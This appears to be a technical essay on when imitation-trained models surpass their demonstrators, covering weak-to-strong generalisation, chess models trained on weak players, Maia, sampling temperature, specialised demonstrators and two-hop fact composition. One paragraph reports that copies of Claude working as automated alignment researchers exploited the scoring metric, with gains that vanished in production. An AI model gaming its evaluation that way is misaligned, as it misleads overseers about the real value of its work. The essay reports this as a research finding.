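Students showed clear signs of copying their teachers' errors. When they learned to predict people's preferences between chatbot responses from much weaker teachers, their accuracy often rose and then fell before they had gone through the training data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language questions, but finding the peak required the correct answers. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher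 is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be copying at least a third of the teacher's mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting smaller models' errors from limited data. People's errors may be easier to copy, because pretraining on human writing exposes a model to common misconceptions many times but doesn't teach it the peculiar mistakes of a small language model. Burns and colleagues note that their results may therefore be too optimistic about human teachers, and the same concern applies equally to models that imitate human demonstrators.

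A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good its students will be. A student can in principle avoid all the errors of a teacher that is wrong at random 20% of the time, but it will inherit the errors of a teacher that is wrong on only 10% of questions if those questions are easy to recognise. For this reason, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) recommends choosing teachers by the errors their students inherit.

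A common systematic error is to rely on a misleading cue. A classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, because few of its pictures show cows anywhere else. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, compare the share of exceptions, such as cows away from grass, in the teacher's training data with their share in the data it labels for the student. With enough labels, the student always improves on the teacher if the two shares are equal. The gain shrinks with the square of the difference between them and may vanish. To remedy this, they train the student again on only the examples where it is most confident.

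The simplest defence is to stop training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, for a simple neural network with abundant data, early in training the student already fits all the correct labels and generalises better than its teacher. Another defence is to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradict the teacher. When Burns and colleagues tried this on language questions, the median share of the gap that students recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teachers and largest students. It slightly hurt smaller students' performance, and none of the methods they tried worked on every task.

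One can also discard labels that are likely to be wrong. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a teacher with 8 billion parameters answer each mathematics question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. A student with 70 billion parameters scored 75.2% on GSM8K after training on all the labels and 80.3% after training on the filtered ones. But strict filtering removes hard questions. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it lowered average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. Shi and colleagues therefore let the improved student answer the discarded questions, filtered its answers the same way, and retrained the original model on both sets, which raised the GSM8K score to 81.5%.

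By their measure, the student recovered 120% of the gap, up from 7% without filtering, so it did better than a copy trained on correct answers. The percentages look dramatic partly because the gap was small. The reported figures imply that the teacher and that copy were only about 5.6 percentage points apart.

*Trust Functions* replaces agreement with a filter trained on a small set of correctly labelled examples to identify which of the teacher's labels to trust. This should help with confident mistakes, which a teacher repeats in all ten answers, but a pure imitator has no such examples and so cannot train the filter.

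Anthropic's recent *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Copies of the company's model, Claude, then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. They could test their ideas by measuring the share of the gap recovered, which requires correct answers. Anthropic reports that the copies also found unexpected ways to exploit the scoring, and it warns against methods that fit the measure too closely. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished when the company tried the method in production.

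## Chess models trained on weak players

With chess ratings, we can compare an imitator directly with its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models, called ChessFormers, only on games by players below a certain rating, then measured how well the models played. Two became much stronger than any player they had learned from. The third played no better than the best players in its training data, and the reason is less clear.

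### Learning chess from text

The games came from Lichess, a free online chess server whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and the third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each larger pool includes the smaller ones.

In the training data, each game is a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", followed by the result. The model learns to predict this text one character at a time. It gets no board, no rules and no player ratings, so it has to infer from the moves where the pieces are. Because the result comes last, the model cannot use it to tell the winner's moves from the loser's.

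Each model is a 50-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Training took 6 to 12 hours and covered 12.5 billion characters, or roughly 30 million games if a game takes about 400 characters.

### Measuring playing strength

Lichess uses a rating system called Glicko-2, which keeps three numbers for each player: a rating, a deviation that expresses how uncertain the rating is, and a volatility that expresses how erratic the player's results are. The rating rises when a player scores better than expected, and it moves further when the deviation is large. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and both ratings are well established, a player rated $r$ can expect to score about

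$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s-r)/400}}$$

per game against a player rated $s$. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 450 points means 93%. New players start at 1500, as *Maia-2* (2024) mentions, and Zhang and colleagues put the average player at about the same level.

The ChessFormers played against Stockfish, a very strong chess engine that can also play at handicapped levels, rather than against people. To rate these levels, the researchers had levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games on Lichess against versions of Maia, the chess program that had inspired their work. With a tenth of a second per move, the three levels earned ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of about 45, 45 and 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and these 300 games determined its rating.

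All three Stockfish levels were stronger than the models, so most of the information came from the games against level 1. By the formula above, a model rated 1450 would score about 47 points in the 300 games, 36 of them against level 1. A model rated 1500 would score about 57. Even if the ratings of the Stockfish levels were exact, luck would make the measured rating uncertain by roughly 60 rating points either way.

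A ChessFormer can also output an illegal move or text that isn't a move. It gets five attempts per turn and loses the game if they all fail. This rule probably favours high temperatures, because the attempts vary more. A model that fails independently on 10% of its attempts would fail all five only once in 100,000 turns, but at a temperature near 0, a model whose first attempt is illegal would usually repeat the same move on the other four.

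| Highest rating in the training data | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 | 450 to 500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 | 200 |
| 1500 | About 1500 | None |

Zhang and colleagues give the rating of the model trained on the weakest players as "around 1500" in one place and about 1450 in another, a difference well within the margin of error. They tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, and the models exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures. This agrees with the proof that sampling at temperature 1 cannot beat the best demonstrator, although a real model's own errors would also weaken it at temperature 1.

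### What a lower temperature changes

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues defined a quantity they call *favor*. Let $f$ be the model at temperature 1 and $f'$ the same model at a lower temperature. In position $x$, the favor of $f'$ over $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f'(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is Stockfish's estimate of the probability of winning after move $y$. The positions are those that arise when the model plays at the lower temperature.

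The model with the cap of 1000 played 100 games at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1, averaging 38.2 moves per game. For every position, the model also generated 100 moves at temperature 1 for comparison with the move it actually played. The table gives the average probability of winning and how often the model's move was among the best according to Stockfish.

| Temperature | Probability of winning | Best move | Top three | Top five |
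|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the estimated probability of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain varied widely between positions and exceeded 5 points in some. This makes sense, because many moves are about equally good in a quiet position, but a single mistake can lose the game in a sharp one. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned a black rook to the queen, and Black loses a lot of material unless the rook moves to one particular square. As the temperature falls, the model's probability concentrates on that move.

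The gains in a game cannot simply be added up. Over 38.2 moves they would total 82 percentage points, which is impossible for a model that wins less than half the time. Such a sum is valid under the theorem that inspired the measure only if $r$ is the probability of winning when the model continues at temperature 1 against the same opponent. Stockfish's estimate does not depend on how well this model would continue, so the favor is best understood as a measure of the quality of individual moves.

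It also compares the model only with itself. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often players rated 1000 find Stockfish's best move, so the increase from 22.6% to 29.6% does not show that the model finds it more often than those players do. They also did not report the favor for the model with the 1500 cap. If lowering the temperature improved that model's moves just as much, its failure to beat its cap would need a different explanation from theirs.

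### Less varied moves

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training data were less diverse. In their view, a player rated 1000 may be like a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 is not like a noisy player rated 2000. Voting can remove only random mistakes, so it cannot make up for an understanding of chess that most of the voters lack.

They measured diversity by normalised entropy. If players choose move $y$ in a position with probability $q(y)$, and there are $m$ legal moves, this is

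$$\frac{-\sum_y q(y)\log_2 q(y)}{\log_2 m}$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when all legal moves are equally common. If players are evenly split between two of 20 legal moves, it is 0.23. The researchers drew a million games from each pool and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left between 2,681 and 3,169 positions per pool. As they had expected, average entropy was highest for the pool capped at 1000 and lowest for the one capped at 1500.

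The measure covers only positions that recur often. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes most positions between about the sixteenth move and the endgame. A model's ability to avoid blunders probably matters most in those positions.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether the moves are good. Suppose 60% of players choose the right move and 40% choose a blunder. The entropy would be the same if the percentages were swapped, but the model at temperature 0 would then always play the blunder instead of the right move. In the opening, players may choose different moves that are all good, which raises the entropy even though a vote would have no mistakes to correct. A more direct test would measure how often the most popular move is better than the moves players make on average.

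Stronger players probably agree on a move more often because they make fewer mistakes. We would then expect entropy to fall as the rating cap rises, regardless of why the third model failed to beat its demonstrators. With only three pools and one failure, we can't tell whether low diversity was the cause.

### A shared limit near 1500

All three models ended up at about the same rating, which suggests a simpler explanation. A network of this size, trained for this long only on text, may be unable to play much better than 1500, whoever its demonstrators are. This is an inference, but the training schedule supports it. Zhang and colleagues' published settings lower the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, over 400,000 steps. Training stopped after 100,000, when the rate would still have been about 87% of its peak. Networks usually improve as the rate falls,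 so all three models may have been able to improve further.

If the same network rose well above 1500 when trained on much stronger players, capacity would not be the limit. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test, but Maia provides a rough substitute, though unlike a ChessFormer it takes the board position as input. CSSLab (2020), the research group that created Maia, trained nine versions on 12 million games each. Each version learned from players in a single 100-point rating range, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999.

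*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that searching ahead made Maia worse at predicting human moves, so its developers turned search off. Maia plays the move it assigns the highest probability, much like a ChessFormer at temperature 0.

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports a rating of 1487 in blitz, a fast form of chess, for the version trained on players rated in the 1100s, and Lichess showed 1459 in 2024. The version trained on players rated in the 1900s had a Lichess blitz rating of only 1644 in 2024 and 1686 in 2026. The models' ratings differed by less than 200 points, although those of the players they learned from differed by 800.

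The gap almost disappears on puzzles. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the blogger jk_182 gave three versions of Maia 20,552 chess puzzles from Lichess. He counted a puzzle as solved if the model found the first move. The versions trained on players rated about 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435. In most of the positions he had looked at beforehand, the models agreed, so they were either all right or all wrong.

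Maia therefore shows the same pattern as the ChessFormers. This may be because players at different levels mostly favour the same moves, and stronger players depart from them less often. A vote among weak players would then be nearly as strong as a vote among better ones, and the model capped at 1500 would fail only because it had a higher rating to beat.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Maia falls more than 200 points short of the players rated in the 1900s, and always playing their most common move seems unlikely to cause so large a drop. The network probably often fails to predict their harder moves, since a strong player may calculate several moves ahead, while the network has to find the move without searching.

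### Mistakes that a vote keeps

In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain Maia's strength much as Zhang and colleagues do. They compare the 1100 version to a committee of players at that level, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They add that this version still makes many human-like blunders.

These blunders are partly predictable, which suggests that weak players are not just strong players with added noise. If they were, CSSLab points out, no model could capture the style of players rated 1100, because nobody can predict random blunders. But every version of Maia predicts moves best near the level it was trained on. Even when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In those cases the blunder is the model's most likely move,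 so lowering the temperature cannot remove it. In the other cases its most likely move is a different one, though not necessarily a good one.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied such positions with Maia-2, a newer version of Maia that takes the players' ratings as an input. The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2's most likely move is a blunder at the lowest rating setting but the best move at higher ones. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the winning probability by more than 10 percentage points. The information the model encodes about the position hardly seems to change with the rating setting. The researchers could detect 172 features of chess positions, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal activity with about 96% accuracy at every rating.

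Retraining only the last layer of the network, with the best moves as targets, raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8% in new positions of the same kind. Maia-2 therefore already had most of the information it needed to find a better move in these positions. It had blundered because its task was to predict what a weak player would do.

An imitator's low rating therefore does not prove that its network is too small. However, some of Maia-2's knowledge may come from strong players' games, which a ChessFormer capped at 1000 was not trained on. The retraining also used correct answers, which pure imitation does not provide.

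### A teacher with few mistakes to remove

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on the output of a strong engine, Stockfish 16, instead of weak players. Their data set, ChessBench, contains 10 million games and 15 billion data points from Stockfish's evaluations of the positions and legal moves. The models had up to 270 million parameters and learned to predict either these evaluations or Stockfish's choice of move. Without searching ahead, the best model reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people.

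The ChessBench models show that a transformer can play far above 1500 without search, so the absence of search alone cannot explain the ratings of the ChessFormers or Maia. The ChessFormers could still have a limit near 1500, because the ChessBench models were larger and had much better training data.

The model rated 2895 also doesn't transcend its teacher. Stockfish is far stronger, and *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a perfect copy of Stockfish as still out of reach. Stockfish makes few scattered mistakes that a low temperature could remove, so almost any move where the model differs from Stockfish is likely to be the model's mistake. A model trained on weak players has far more to gain from a low temperature, even though it ends up much weaker overall.

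### Ratings against engines and against people

The rating caps are based on games against people, while the ChessFormers' ratings are based on games against Stockfish. Comparing the two assumes that a player's chance of winning depends only on the difference in rating, not on the opponent's style.

This failed for the ChessBench model, whose rating was lower against other programs than against people. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* reports two of the developers' explanations. People tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on and sometimes save the game, and programs may punish an occasional tactical mistake more severely. If the same holds for the ChessFormers, their ratings against Stockfish understate their strength against people. But a handicapped engine also makes strange mistakes, and a ChessFormer might benefit from these more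 than a person would, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

Lichess ratings from different years are also hard to compare. Lichess has changed its rating algorithm without recalculating old ratings, according to *Rating System* (2025). A forum post, *why is there rating deflation on lichess*, reports that three Maia bots lost more than 100 points in three years and suggests that ratings across the site fell by a similar amount. Adding 100 points to the rating of the Maia trained on players rated in the 1900s would still leave it below theirs.

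Human players also have to manage a clock. They blunder when time is short and can lose on time, which lowers their ratings. When CSSLab tested Maia, it left out moves made with less than 30 seconds remaining to avoid near-random play. A ChessFormer never gets into time trouble, so its demonstrators might close part of the gap if they could play without a clock.

A player who is improving quickly may also be much better than his current rating, so the best demonstrator in a large pool is probably somewhat stronger than the cap. To explain away the result for the model capped at 1000, all these effects together would have to account for at least 450 points, which seems unlikely, but 200 points would be enough for the model capped at 1300. Maia makes the basic result more credible because it earned its rating on the site where its demonstrators played, and the version trained on players rated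 in the 1100s was still rated about 350 points above them.

### Questions about Wikipedia passages

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of temperature on language models. They had several existing models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, at different temperatures. One score counted only answers that matched the reference answer word for word, and another, called F1, gave partial credit for shared words. A third used a separate language model to judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Lower temperatures improved performance.

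As in the other language-model experiments, the model's score cannot be compared with a demonstrator's, because most of the people who wrote the training text never answered the test questions.

The improvement could also come from removing the models' own errors. Suppose everyone who wrote the training text would answer a question correctly, but a model has learned this imperfectly and gives the right answer a probability of only 80%. At temperature 0 the model is always right, a gain of 20 percentage points, but it only matches its demonstrators.

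## Demonstrators with different specialities

People tend to answer questions they know something about, so an imitator learns each topic mostly from competent people and can beat every demonstrator, even at temperature 1. The proof that this can't happen at temperature 1 assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer every question. Sometimes an imitator can also combine what different people know into an answer that none of them could give.

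### When people mostly answer what they know

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, both score 70%. If each supplies 80% of the recorded answers in their own field, the imitator scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$. Its score drops to 70%, the same as theirs, if each supplies half the answers in each field, and to 58% if each supplies only 20% of the answers in their own field.

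Cunningham points out that on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, the least accurate people often seem to talk the most. An imitator will therefore answer questions about star signs as an astrologer would.

Specialisation can also let the right answer win the vote when most demonstrators share a misconception. If 20 people know a fact and 80 share the same false belief, but the 20 write about the subject five times as often, they supply 100 right answers for every 80 wrong ones, and the model gives the right answer at temperature 0.

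### A necessary condition and an exact one

Abreu and colleagues write $g(i \mid x)$ for the probability that a recorded answer to $x$ comes from demonstrator $i$. The mixture is then a weighted average, $\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_i g(i \mid x) f_i(y \mid x)$, with weights that vary from question to question. Their Theorem 2.1 covers two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$. If the imitator beats both at temperature 1, then

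$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Roughly, the demonstrator who answers a question more often must also tend to be the one who answers it better.

To derive this, compare the imitator with $a$. Its expected reward on $x$ is $g(a \mid x)\,r_x(f_a) + g(b \mid x)\,r_x(f_b)$, and the two weights sum to 1. Subtracting $r_x(f_a)$ and averaging over the test shows that the imitator beats $a$ exactly when

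$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(b \mid x)\,(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))\big] > 0$$

By the same argument, it beats $b$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(a \mid x)\,(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\big] > 0$$

Together these two inequalities are necessary and sufficient for transcendence. Adding them gives the theorem's condition, but the sum can be positive even when one of its terms is negative, so meeting the theorem's condition does not guarantee transcendence.

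Suppose $a$ is right 90% of the time on every question, $b$ is right 60% of the time, and $a$ supplies 80% of all answers. The better demonstrator always answers more often, and the theorem's expression is $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, which is positive. Yet the imitator scores only 84%, below $a$'s 90%, because the answers it takes from $b$ are less likely to be right.

Write $T$ for the theorem's expression and $R_a$ and $R_b$ for the demonstrators' overall scores. Since the weights sum to 1, the imitator's score is

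$$\frac{R_a + R_b}{2} + \frac{T}{2}$$

The condition $T > 0$ therefore means only that the imitator beats the average of the two demonstrators. To beat the better one, it needs $T > |R_a - R_b|$, which combines the two exact inequalities into one. The lawyer and the doctor have equal scores, so any positive $T$ is enough, and here $T$ is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. In the example where $a$ is better everywhere, $T$ is 0.18 and the gap between the scores is 0.3, so the imitator does not beat $a$. Specialisation is most useful among people who are about equally good overall.

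### An experiment with simulated specialists

Abreu and colleagues tested selection on their network of invented facts. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated demonstrator a different accuracy in each cluster. Overall, every demonstrator had only 1% of the facts right in some runs and 10% in others. When writing about an entity, a demonstrator included each fact with probability

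$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

where $s$ is the demonstrator's accuracy in that fact's cluster. At $\alpha = 0$ the demonstrators write down everything they believe. At $\alpha = 1$ they write nothing about clusters in which they are always wrong.

For a simplified calculation of how much $\alpha$ matters, suppose each demonstrator is always right in some clusters and always wrong in the rest, and the same share of demonstrators knows each fact. The table gives the share of written statements that are correct, which is also a perfect imitator's score at temperature 1.

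| $\alpha$ | Each knows 1% of the facts | Each knows 10% of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 69% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

When each person knows only a few subjects, even a slight tendency to write about the rest fills the data with errors, because there are so many subjects they don't know.

Abreu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1 and trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs each time. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough demonstrators it was almost perfect at both levels of knowledge. The number of demonstrators matters because at least one of them has to know each fact. If 100 demonstrators each know a random 1% of the facts, about 37% of the facts are known to none of them.

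Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but their simulated demonstrators made random errors independently of one another, and the model apparently answered at temperature 0. A vote could therefore have removed many of the errors without selection. The experiment supports the claim that keeping to one's field helps, but it doesn't test whether this is enough to overcome a shared misconception.

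### Working out who is answering

An imitator can select more sharply if it has information about who produced an answer. Beliaev and colleagues, whose algorithm needs a record of who gave each demonstration, model demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$ as a blend of the best policy $\pi^*$ and random choice among the $m$ possible actions:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{m}$$

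The expertise $\rho_i(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the demonstrator's skills match those the situation requires. The algorithm estimates both sets of skills from the data. It searches for the policy and levels of expertise that together make the recorded actions most probable, then uses only the policy.

The test used three small computer games, in which a player has to reach a goal, get past lava or unlock a door. Each of three simulated demonstrators had mastered a different game. In the other two, it played well with probability $\beta$ and otherwise moved at random. The table gives average rewards, where 1 is the maximum.

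| $\beta$ | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The learned policy beats the demonstrators by a wide margin when each is good at only one game, but does slightly worse than they do when all of them are good at every game. In the second case, choosing among demonstrators gains little, and the policy still makes errors of its own. The method assumes that unskilled demonstrators act at random. If most demonstrators shared a bad habit, the algorithm would probably treat the habit as the best policy and those who avoided it as unskilled.

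Language models usually aren't told who wrote a text, but they can infer a good deal about the author from what they have read so far. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model similar to the ChessFormers on 16 million Lichess games. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when it used the activity of an untrained network.

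Karvonen then derived a "skill vector", a pattern of activity that distinguishes strong players' games from weak players', and added it to the model's activity during play. Against Stockfish's lowest level, on boards that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. He suggests, as one possible explanation, that the random moves had led the model to predict weak play. From the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. The vector seems mainly to correct a wrong inference about the players' skill, so the result is not evidence that the model became stronger than the players it learned from. Their average rating of 1690 was already above the model's level.

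Developers can also tell the model what skill level to play at. The model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) receives both players' ratings before the moves, each encoded as a blend of two markers, one for very weak play and one for very strong play. In positions that Jiao and colleagues selected, Maia-2's share of best moves rose from 14.4% at the lowest stated ratings to 89.4% at stated ratings of 1800 to 1999, although the effect on ordinary positions must be smaller. By contrast, *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a chess language model whose moves barely changed with the stated rating, perhaps because it had learned one average policy for all levels.

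For ordinary text, the equivalent of a rating is the source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. They tested the model on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. It answered 60.9% correctly when the address of a trivia site came before the questions, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. In another test, they invented a suitable address for each of ten tasks, which raised the model's average score by 0.5 points. An ordinary model gained only 0.1 points, because it had not been trained with addresses.

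Such labels don't always help. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, although they caught up when the prompt was longer. A model that usually receives the label gets less practice at inferring it. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), labels placed before the text speed up training only if they are detailed, so a rough label of good or bad helps little.

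Telling a chatbot that it is an expert can make it less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a short instruction to this effect lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a longer one lowered it to 66.3%. They suggest that the instruction shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. A web address works in Gao and colleagues' model because it accompanied particular sources throughout training, but the words "you are an expert" have no comparable link to the most accurate authors.

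### Asking for a good result

If the data record how well each demonstration turned out, a learner can select which demonstrations to imitate by their results instead of their source. This goes beyond pure imitation because the learner sees rewards, but it still learns only to predict actions. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) analyse this method in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* During training, the model predicts each action from the situation and the *return*, the total reward of the whole demonstration. In use, it receives a high target return and predicts the action of a demonstrator who achieved it.

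With unlimited data, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, given a target return $g$, is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrators chose $a$. Actions that led to the target more often than average gain probability, and the rest lose it.

Suppose 75% of players choose a move that wins 40% of the time, and 25% choose one that wins 80% of the time. Together they win half their games. The better move appears in 40% of those wins, so a model asked for a win plays it 40% of the time and wins 56% of its games. This is better than the average player but worse than a player who always chooses the better move, because the weaker move is popular enough to account for most of the wins.

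The method can also favour actions that succeeded by luck. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, half the demonstrators choose a safe action and half a gamble. Suppose the safe action always earns 0.99, while the gamble earns 1 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise. Only the gamble ever earns 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 always gambles, and its average reward is 0.01. Asking for 0.99 would solve the problem here, but in another of their examples no target return leads to the best action.

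They prove that the method works if outcomes are nearly predictable and the target is one that demonstrators sometimes reached. If each of $H$ steps has an unpredictable outcome with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and a share $\alpha_f$ of demonstrations reached the target, the model's expected return falls short of the target by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

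The target also has to fall as the model collects reward. For long tasks, $\alpha_f$ can be extremely small, because a demonstration with a very high return must go well at almost every step.

Selecting whole demonstrations also misses the chance for *stitching*, which means joining the good parts of different demonstrations. Suppose one recorded run earns 50 points in its first half and 31 in its second, while another earns 20 and then 60. Both pass through the same midpoint. The best recorded total is 81, but the first half of the first run followed by the second half of the second would earn 110. A model given a target of 81 points, and then a target of the remaining 31 at the midpoint, repeats the first run.

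*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the model's target at every step to the highest return that any demonstration achieved from that point on. At the midpoint, the target is then 60 instead of 31, and the model gets 110 in total. This method doesn't always find the best combination. If the first run had earned only 10 points in its second half, its total would have been 60, and the model would have started with the other run and finished with 80. Liu and colleagues show that a version that looks several steps ahead can overcome this limit.

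### Answers that no demonstrator knows

Stitching combines familiar actions into a new sequence, and knowledge can be combined in a similar way. Suppose a music historian knows that a composer died in the town of Tarn, and a political reporter knows that Tarn's mayor is Olen Reed. Neither can name the mayor of the town where the composer died. A model trained to imitate both has access to both facts, but none of its demonstrations answer the question.

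Abreu and colleagues call this a two-hop question because the answer is two steps away in the network of facts. The question never occurs in training, so whether the model answers it correctly depends on how it generalises.

To show when it should, they compare two ways of answering two-hop questions. One memorises the answer to every two-hop question in the training data. The other stores single facts and looks up two in a row, so that

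$$h(a, r_1, r_2) = g\big(g(a, r_1),\, r_2\big)$$

The function $g(a, r)$ returns the entity that has relation $r$ to $a$. If $a$ is the composer, $r_1$ is "place of death" and $r_2$ is "mayor", the inner lookup returns Tarn and the outer lookup returns Olen Reed. Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but only the one that composes facts can answer new questions.

Suppose the learner prefers whichever method is simpler, measured by the number of entries it has to store. Memorising takes one entry per training example, or $|D|$ in all. Composing takes at most one entry for each of the $|F^{(1)}|$ single facts, plus a fixed cost $\kappa$ for the machinery that chains two lookups together. Composing is therefore at least as simple when

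$$|D| \ge |F^{(1)}| + \kappa$$

(If the two sides are exactly equal, the methods may tie, so a guarantee requires slightly more examples.)

There can be enough examples because facts combine in many ways. Suppose ten composers died in Tarn and people know ten facts about the town. These 20 facts give 100 two-hop questions, but a training example requires one person to know both facts it combines. If ten people each know one death and one fact about the town, they can supply only ten examples. That is fewer than the 20 facts, so memorising the examples is simpler than composing. If two people each know five of the deaths and five of the facts about the town, each can answer 25 questions, and the resulting 50 examples favour composing as long as $\kappa$ is below 30. Narrow specialisation creates questions that nobody can answer, but it also removes the examples that would teach a model to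 answer them.

### The two-hop experiment

Abreu and colleagues tested this with a one-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.2. Each simulated demonstrator knew one cluster of facts and made no errors. The model trained on six million paragraphs of single facts and on up to 80,000 two-hop examples, each combining two facts known to the same demonstrator. It then answered two-hop questions that combined facts known to different demonstrators.

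| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest answer of the right kind | 20% |
| Model trained on all 80,000 examples | 34% |
| The same, with single facts phrased in several ways | 37% |
| Model that writes out the intermediate step | Over 60% |

The 20% baseline matters because some answers are much more common than others, so a model could score well above zero without combining anything. Rephrasing the two-hop examples as well had no effect.

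The model knew almost all the single facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the low score of 34%. The condition for composing also seems to hold. The 80,000 examples outnumber the roughly 54,500 facts by about 25,500, so composing should be simpler unless its fixed overhead, which Abreu and colleagues do not estimate, is larger than that difference.

The result is even more puzzling because the model must already store the single facts to complete the ordinary paragraphs. Memorising the two-hop examples would add 80,000 entries, while composing the facts would add only a fixed amount of storage. One possible explanation is that a transformer processes its input through a fixed series of layers. To answer in one go, it must find the town in an early layer and the mayor in a later one. If it has stored the town's mayor only in the early layers, which is enough for one-step questions, it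 can't use that fact for the second step and may have to store it again in a later layer. Abreu and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this explanation, in which larger models got better at recalling the first fact in such questions but not the second.

Real training also doesn't search for the solution with the fewest entries. The researchers repeated the two-hop examples 20 times in each of ten passes through the data, so the model had many chances to memorise them. If a preference for simplicity made the model switch from memorising to composing, we would expect accuracy to jump once there were enough examples. Instead it rose steadily with the number of examples, which looks more like gradual practice. Many facts may never have appeared as the second half of an example, because no demonstrator knew a suitable first half.

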